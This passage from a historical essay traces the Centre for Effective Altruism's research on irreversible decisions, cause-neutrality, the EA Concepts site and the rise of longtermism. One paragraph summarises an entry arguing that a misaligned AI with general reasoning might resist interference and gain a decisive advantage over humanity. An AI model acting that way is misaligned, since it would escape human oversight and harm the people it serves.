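Now suppose that a year of research would reveal which figure is right, and that both the research and the growth are free. The movement would then grow only in the good case, so waiting is worth 140 (the average of 180 and 100), which is 30 more than growing immediately. But if a large movement could become small again with a loss of 10, it could grow at once and shrink if things went badly. This is worth 135 on average, so waiting would add only 5. Not knowing whether shrinking would lose 10 or 1,000 would be another reason to do the research first.

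Schubert and Garfinkel recognized that waiting is useless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, thought that people who used the argument often forgot such conditions. Delay helps only if it leads to better information or circumstances, and it has downsides too. In the example, a delay whose downsides exceed 30 is a mistake. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, since some effects fade once people stop sustaining them.

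One of the lesser considerations in the 2017 paper is that irreversibility and uncertainty tend to go together. A movement rarely reverses a hard-to-reverse step once it has taken it, so the steps still under debate are mostly ones it has never tried and knows little about. Taking several such steps at once is riskier still, because each can unpredictably change the value of the others. Keeping options open may also be worth more to effective altruists than to most groups, because they are willing to switch to better causes when they find them.

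### When one member can decide for everyone

A single member of a movement can sometimes make a hard-to-reverse decision for everyone. Any guest can spoil a surprise party by telling the guest of honour, so whether it stays secret depends on the most talkative guest. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people can act alone, the more likely one of them is to act, even if it is a bad idea. If each of 50 people independently has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

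Schubert and Garfinkel thought that, of the three examples, norms of honesty and integrity were probably the most exposed to this danger, because a small group can ruin a shared reputation. A single organization would struggle to make the movement large if the rest resisted. As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that members deliberate together, or defer to others, before acting alone.

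### The long-run argument

Schubert and Garfinkel argued that if a movement repeatedly has the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum above zero, the movement will almost certainly take it eventually. They therefore expected most movements that could become large, political and lax about integrity to end up that way by default, including effective altruism.

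With a constant 2% chance each year, the probability of avoiding the step for 50 years is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of taking it is therefore 64%. Other invented assumptions lead to very different results:

| Yearly chance of taking the step | Taken within 50 years | Taken within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 64% | 87% |
| Always 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% at first, then a tenth lower each year | 18% | 18% |
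| Always 2%, but the movement also has a 5% chance each year of dissolving | 28% | 29% |

The argument therefore depends mostly on the minimum probability. A movement that becomes steadily better at resisting a step, for instance by building strong institutions, may never take it. The argument also assumes that the movement lasts, which Schubert and Garfinkel acknowledged in a footnote with Keynes's quip that "in the long run we will all be dead".

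A third assumption is that movements rarely go back. Suppose a movement has a 2% chance each year of turning political and, once political, a 10% chance each year of becoming apolitical again. In the long run it would be political about a sixth of the time. If the chance of going back were 1%, it would be political two thirds of the time. The paper gave no evidence on how often real movements reverse such steps, so its prediction is best read as a warning about what can happen if nobody pays attention.

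### The dispute over conceptual research

When the paper appeared on the EA Forum, the first critic called it well written but said that nobody really disagreed with it. The critic thought the movement produced too much armchair writing, because it is easy to do and earns praise, and too little bold empirical work. Cotton-Barratt answered that such papers help newcomers catch up with current thinking and provide solid foundations for larger steps later. The critic agreed that these two benefits made up most of the value of such papers, but still thought similar empirical work was much more valuable.

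Ryan Carey went further, calling the paper's title "pretty tautological" and saying that many researchers interested in the long-run future wanted less philosophical analysis at the margin. He would have preferred proposals for concrete projects, reviews of empirical literature and studies of what technologies can and cannot do. He argued that people who write project proposals build on scientific knowledge and similar past projects, and rarely need a general paper about options. He made the same criticism of much of the EA Concepts website.

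One reply was that Carey might have been talking to an unrepresentative group, as other researchers had reached no such consensus. In support of Carey, a commenter quoted 2014 advice from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead doubted that most highly abstract philosophy, including some of his own earlier work, would change decisions. He also thought it was too early to develop frameworks for comparing causes and preferred to gather facts about promising causes first.

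Another commenter defended theory, arguing that effective altruism itself began as theoretical work informed by evidence and that game theory had proved useful for analysing real situations. The commenter thought research on the value of information might similarly help people decide when to explore new options. Carey replied that the Gittins index, a mathematical rule for such choices, dates from 1979 and that much of its benefit came decades later. He thought the movement could not wait that long, because research communities were growing fast, which made early work to shape them highly valuable, and because he saw a double-digit percentage chance of human-level AI by 2032.

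Carey's opponent then pointed out that a need for more concrete work does not make any particular paper useless. Carey objected that this misrepresented him, since he had argued from the start that this paper was mostly not new and that the movement already put too much into papers of its kind. He estimated that about half of the disagreement was about whether the movement did too little philosophical analysis or too much.

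Other comments on the same page suggest that the paper's advice was less obvious than its title. One reader considered the warning about politics timely and controversial, because well-known effective altruists had worked hard on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and on preventing Brexit. An organizer from the Netherlands said he had first aimed to get as many participants, donations and pledges as possible, as fast as possible, which seemed to call for emotional marketing and television. He had met organizers elsewhere who thought similarly, and asked CEA's researchers to advise them directly. His account is good evidence for Cotton-Barratt's point about newcomers. It also partly supports Carey, because the organizer needed advice on particular decisions, which the paper left to be judged case by case.

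### FTX and politics

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The scandal hurt the reputation of the whole community, though most of its members had nothing to do with FTX. *Considering Considerateness* describes the same kind of harm on a far smaller scale, caused by exaggerated claims about a charity.

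However, the collapse is a weak test of the paper's more distinctive claim, that altruists should be more honest than common sense requires, because fraud already violates ordinary morality and the law. Tench's GiveWell example has the same problem. The collapse also can't show whether the paper made anyone more honest, since nobody can observe the misconduct the paper may have prevented.

According to *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, members had only just begun to reckon with how much the new money had changed the community when FTX collapsed. Funding then shrank almost overnight, which did serious harm, much as Schubert and Garfinkel had feared for a movement that shrinks. But their paper was about growth in general and did not discuss dependence on a single donor whose young company might fail, which was the more immediate danger.

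In the interview, Schubert favoured giving politicians expert advice on important questions such as existential risk, and was wary of party campaigning. He was not necessarily against individuals running for office, and said that more political involvement might be right "five years down the line". In May 2022, about four and a half years later, the effective altruist Carrick Flynn lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon, after a political group funded mainly by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him. The campaign did not turn effective altruism into an arm of the Democratic Party, so a single partisan step is evidently not always irreversible. It is harder to tell how much the campaign changed the movement's image, because Bankman-Fried's fraud soon overshadowed it.

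The unilateralist's curse has held up better. In a later Forum discussion of Open Philanthropy's influence, one participant said that even a major funder could not keep Bankman-Fried off podcasts, or stop the one or two effective altruists who seemed to have joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The participant added that the funder could withhold money afterwards, but that this would badly damage its reputation in the community.

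Members of the movement discussed the 2017 paper again when they began to expect large donations from people with shares in the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. A Forum user highlighted it because the movement might again develop in several different ways. Commenters repeated Carey's complaint about tautology and warned that too much worry about irreversibility could leave the money unspent when there were good reasons to use it quickly.

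## EA Concepts, and how the long-term future and AI entered the writing

Three months before the argument over hard-to-reverse decisions, the team heard that Effective Altruism Concepts, or EA Concepts, a reference website with nearly 200 short entries, was too abstract. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) launched the site on 5 December, the team named three problems it wanted to ease: some important ideas had no convenient page to refer to, people new to an area couldn't tell what to read first, and it was hard to see how the branches of research fitted into one project.

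The team described the site as something between a reading list, an encyclopedia and a textbook. The team started from the best outside material it knew and wrote short articles that people could read in any order. A conceptual map connected the articles in a tree, with narrower headings under broader ones, so that readers could see where a topic belonged.

In the comments on *A new reference site*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's launch post on the EA Forum, a team member said the site was less for complete beginners than for people who knew some areas and wanted to learn about others. The tree was also meant to help researchers notice "big patches of darkness" where nobody had worked yet. Several readers found the site awkward to use, and one wrote, "my instinct was just to wander away". Another reader wanted to move decision theory into a glossary and make more room for fields such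 as machine learning and synthetic biology. The team agreed that ideal decision-making was irrelevant to most users and should be less prominent, but defended the tree.

One technical correction concerned expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The entry had defended maximizing expected value with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A reader pointed out that the theorem only shows that a rational agent maximizes the expectation of some measure of value, which need not be proportional to the number of lives saved. Suppose someone values outcomes by the square root of lives saved. Saving 30 people for certain then scores about 5.5, and a 50% chance of saving 100 scores 5. This person will choose to save the 30, although the gamble saves 50 on average, and that choice is consistent with the theorem. The entry's author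 agreed and revised the passage twice.

### Entries on indirect effects, existential risk and AI

The short "Indirect effects" entry in Effective Altruism Concepts defines direct effects as relatively obvious and intended, and indirect effects as hard to establish, unintended, or both. For example, handing out bed nets directly reduces malaria, and may more indirectly improve education and speed up economic growth.

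By this definition, the number of steps between cause and effect doesn't matter. If a donor pays for bed nets mainly to raise economic growth, the growth is still an indirect effect, because it is hard to establish. Waste from the nets' packaging is easy to foresee, but it is also indirect, because nobody intends it. The term therefore covers both effects that are hard to estimate and effects that are easy to estimate but also easy to leave out.

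*Future considerations*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, connects indirect effects to the long-term future. Reducing disease in poor countries could have economic benefits that compound across generations and eventually become much larger than the immediate ones. Future events can also make present work less valuable. If a meteor were going to end humanity in a few years, work on climate change would be worth much less.

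In the Effective Altruism Concepts entry *Existential risks*, the team defined existential risks as those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, such as extinction, a brutal totalitarian regime that never ends, or a disaster that leaves a small population unable to rebuild industrial civilization. The argument for prioritizing them is that a life in a hundred years matters as much as a life today, and there may be far more people in the future than there are now. The entry also gives the objections that people may have special responsibilities to those already alive, and that the risks may be so unlikely and so poorly understood that other work is more cost-effective.

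Effective Altruism Concepts' entry on AI, *Existential risks from artificial intelligence*, is more one-sided. According to the entry, AI could help people flourish and even reduce other risks, and most systems at the time were narrow, such as those that played Go or saved power in a data centre. But if people built a machine whose general reasoning was as good as theirs or better, they might find it hard to interfere with. If its behaviour also failed to reflect human values, it might use its superior intelligence to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, even if it were neither conscious nor malicious.

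Each step in this argument is conditional, and the entry gives no probabilities, dates or objections. It is a fair summary of why some people were worried, but not much help to a donor comparing AI with malaria as causes. It refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to introductions by Daniel Dewey, Holden Karnofsky and Victoria Krakovna.

### From website to wiki

CEA must have revised some entries after the launch, because the one on existential risks cites an article that CEA published in late 2017. At some point CEA asked readers how much effort the project deserved, and later stopped work on the site. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, an announcement from about March 2021, explains that CEA "deprioritized" EA Concepts and never returned to it, mostly because a nearly complete list of concepts takes a lot of time to write and maintain.

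Pablo Stafforini, who had helped the research team part-time in 2016 and now had a grant for this work, supplied the new wiki's first articles. When a reader asked why CEA didn't reuse the entries from EA Concepts, the announcement's author replied that CEA was reusing many of them. CEA left out entries that didn't suit the wiki or had become obsolete, such as articles on charity recommendations from 2017.

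The EA Forum Wiki's *Indirect long-term effects* borrows the definitions of direct and indirect effects almost word for word, along with the bed nets example. The borrowed definition of indirect effects doesn't quite fit, because it covers unintended effects of any duration, while the article defines its subject as the long-run effects of work aimed at the short term.

The article on existential risk kept its examples but changed its wording. The EA Concepts version mentioned "mishaps resulting from synthetic biology or artificial intelligence". An editor later replaced "mishaps resulting" with "accidents", according to the edit history of the EA Forum Wiki's *Existential risk*. The current article refers to "unaligned" artificial intelligence, which is closer to the old AI entry's concern about a system that works well but pursues the wrong ends.

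Readers of the 2021 announcement worried that the wiki would fail for the same reason as its predecessors. The announcement's author guessed that 500 articles would flourish with three hours of work each per year, or 125 hours a month. At that rate, the 200 entries of EA Concepts would have needed 50 hours a month, roughly a third of a full-time job and a heavy burden for a team of two with several other duties. Forum users could share the work, and anyone with an account can now edit an article.

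The move had a drawback, however. Under the EA Forum Wiki's guidelines, a new topic should already be the central theme of at least three posts by different authors. This rule keeps out terms that nobody uses, but it also means that the wiki grows around subjects people already write about, whereas the tree was supposed to reveal subjects they weren't writing about.

### Four meanings of "cause-neutral"

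The team also tried to clear up single terms at greater length. Effective altruists often called themselves "cause-neutral", and Schubert found that they meant at least four different things by it. In *Understanding cause-neutrality*, a working paper from March 2017, he gave each a name:

| Term | Meaning | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-impartiality | Choosing causes by impartial estimates of their impact | Cause-partiality |
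| Cause-agnosticism | Being uncertain how causes compare in impact | Cause-decidedness |
| Cause-divergence | Investing in several particular causes | Cause-convergence |
| Cause-generality | Building resources that can help any cause | Cause-specificity |

People most often meant cause-impartiality, which does not entail any of the others. A foundation might compare malaria, factory farming and pandemics without favouring any of them, become confident that pandemics are the best cause to fund, and give its entire budget to a laboratory that develops better masks. The foundation is impartial because it would have chosen malaria if that had ranked first in its estimates. But it is no longer agnostic, it funds only one cause, and the laboratory's work is of little use for the other two.

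A whole community can likewise be impartial and still back a single cause. Conversely, a donor who divides his money between his old school and his home town's museum supports two causes but may never have compared either with anything else. Schubert noted that supporters of many causes may be clinging to old favourites, and that people who all agree on one cause may be victims of groupthink. Judging impartiality therefore requires looking at how people chose as well as where the money went. Even so, someone can apply the scale, tractability and uncrowdedness formula in a way that favours a cause he already liked.

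Impartial people may reach different answers only because some have more money. Suppose an extra dollar does 10 units of good in cause A and 9 in cause B, and the figure for each cause falls by 1 for every $10 million spent on it. A donor with $100,000 should give it all to A. A foundation with $50 million should give $30 million to A and $20 million to B. Another dollar would then do 7 units of good in either cause. Schubert therefore expected the movement to have more reason to spread its resources as it grew.

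He also divided cause-general resources into two kinds. Flexible resources, such as money and people with general skills, can move from one cause to another. Resources with a broad impact, such as good reasoning and a good reputation, help many causes at once without being redirected. Flexible resources partly substitute for supporting several causes, since either protects against having chosen the wrong one. Resources with a broad impact are worth more to a group that supports several causes, because each cause benefits. Flexibility is a matter of degree, since someone who has spent years learning about AI safety may be willing to change causes but will lose much of that knowledge's value by doing so.

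Uncertainty often favours supporting several causes, because a small investment in each can show which deserves more. Schubert gave AI risk as a possible exception. Its potential impact is so large and uncertain that learning more about it might be worth more than learning about most other causes. In that case, even someone agnostic about causes could have reason to concentrate on it. Schubert made this point tentatively in a long survey and didn't estimate the value of such learning.

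### From "too little attention" to "best guess"

Meanwhile, CEA was moving towards a preferred cause of its own. At the end of 2016, it listed among its mistakes paying too little attention to animal suffering and the long-run future. This admission concerned only the charities it promoted. In the first nine months of that year, donors gave £1.3 million to a CEA trust that supported organizations working on global poverty, and CEA planned to extend the trust to other areas.

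CEA's researchers and policy staff were already giving the long-term future much attention. Cotton-Barratt had a multi-year grant to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The grant came from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The policy staff worked with more than 50 collaborators on a report on existential risks for Finland's foreign ministry. They also advised Britain's Parliament and the White House science office on the long-term implications of AI. CEA had recommended a standing body to monitor developments in AI and expected it to go ahead, but acknowledged that others had recommended it too.

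In 2017 CEA put the case for prioritising the long-term future to a wider audience in one of four cause profiles on EffectiveAltruism.org. Jess Whittlestone (2017) wrote that profile, *The Long-Term Future*, which appeared on 16 November. The other three covered animal welfare, global health and building the effective altruism community.

Whittlestone argued that the future could be enormous, that people can probably influence it, and that few are trying to. In a rough calculation, the profile gives civilization a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and after that a 1% chance of settling other planets and lasting up to 100 trillion years. Together, these give a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 trillion years, or 10 billion expected years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add between 1,000 and 10,000 expected years. By comparison,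 ending all war might make the present century twice as good, which is like adding only 100 years.

Nearly all of this value depends on space settlement. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years is worth 10 million expected years. One millionth of that is ten years, a tenth of the value of ending all war. Whittlestone accepted that the estimate might need to be much lower and offered 100 years as a very conservative figure, but even this is ten times too high for a reader who leaves out space settlement and keeps the 1% chance. The comparison also omits the cost of each achievement, which a donor would need to know.

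Much of the profile discusses objections. One comes from "person-affecting" views, on which an act is good only if it is good for people who already exist or will exist regardless. On these views, extinction would be bad for those who die, but the absence of later generations would harm nobody. Whittlestone replied with the non-identity problem. A government's climate policy affects who meets and marries, and so which people are born. If the policy leaves the world worse for them, they cannot complain that it harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. Many people find this hard to accept, which is a reason to judge policies by how good the world is rather than by their effects on particular people.

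Another objection is that if a speculative estimate makes this cause look much more effective than most others, the estimate is probably too high and should be adjusted towards the average. Whittlestone agreed that this was reasonable but said that the case also rested on broader considerations. A reader could also accept the whole argument and conclude that reducing poverty is the best way to improve the long-term future, through the kind of indirect effects described in EA Concepts. The profile's main text mentions AI only once, as a possible source of great suffering.

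A month later, in its review of 18 December 2017, CEA wrote that its "current best guess" was that improving the long-term future was likely to be the best way to help others. It added that there was "a good chance that we are wrong", so it would keep looking for better options. In Schubert's terms, CEA now leaned towards one cause, remained somewhat agnostic, and still invested mainly in general resources, such as conferences and local groups.

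The best guess still affected whom CEA wanted to attract. CEA thought that shaping the long-term future particularly required people who could do full-time research or policy work, so it concentrated on highly engaged members. Its new grants programme funded some machine-learning research, and it planned a small retreat on AI strategy for January 2018.

The second edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, which Dalton edited, appeared in 2018. Readers complained that it gave too much weight to AI and the long-term future. CEA later accepted, on its page about past mistakes, that the edition had appeared to speak for effective altruism as a whole but had reflected the views of some CEA staff. A "best guess" with a good chance of being wrong is a weak basis for devoting far more space to AI than to any other cause in a general introduction. The four separate profiles from the year before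 had handled this better.

The word "longtermism" does not appear in the main text of Whittlestone's profile or in CEA's review. It was spreading by the time MacAskill (2019) discussed how to define it in the post *Longtermism*. He compared a minimal definition, which many people could accept, with a stronger one. He also wanted the word to be compatible with any view about how best to improve the long-run future, so a longtermist need not think that AI is the main problem. CEA has since applied the word to the 2017 profile, listing it as Whittlestone's "article on longtermism".

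Gleiberman, a critic of the movement, denies that there was any change of direction and argues that effective altruism's main aim in practice has been to steer research and policy on emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology, in line with its founders' ideology and its funders' financial interests. CEA's record for 2016 supports part of this, since its staff worked on AI well before it told the public that the long-term future came first. But CEA was also raising substantial sums for poverty charities and reported this as a success. The documents don't establish anyone's motives, but they fit a simpler explanation, that some staff already cared most about the long-term future and their view gradually became the organization's.

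### Former members' work on AI

Several people from the small team have since worked on AI. Askell went to OpenAI and later to Anthropic, where she has worked on the character of its Claude models. Garfinkel became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a programme at FHI. Dalton is the director of Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, and MacAskill is a senior research fellow there. Forethought's *About us* describes its subject as the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, and lists questions including how to control such systems, how to share the wealth they create and what rights to give digital minds.

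All four were already interested in how to do the most good, several worked close to FHI, where AI was a major subject, and jobs in the field multiplied in the following years. They might well have made the same career choices if CEA had never published anything on causes, so it would be a mistake to credit the papers.
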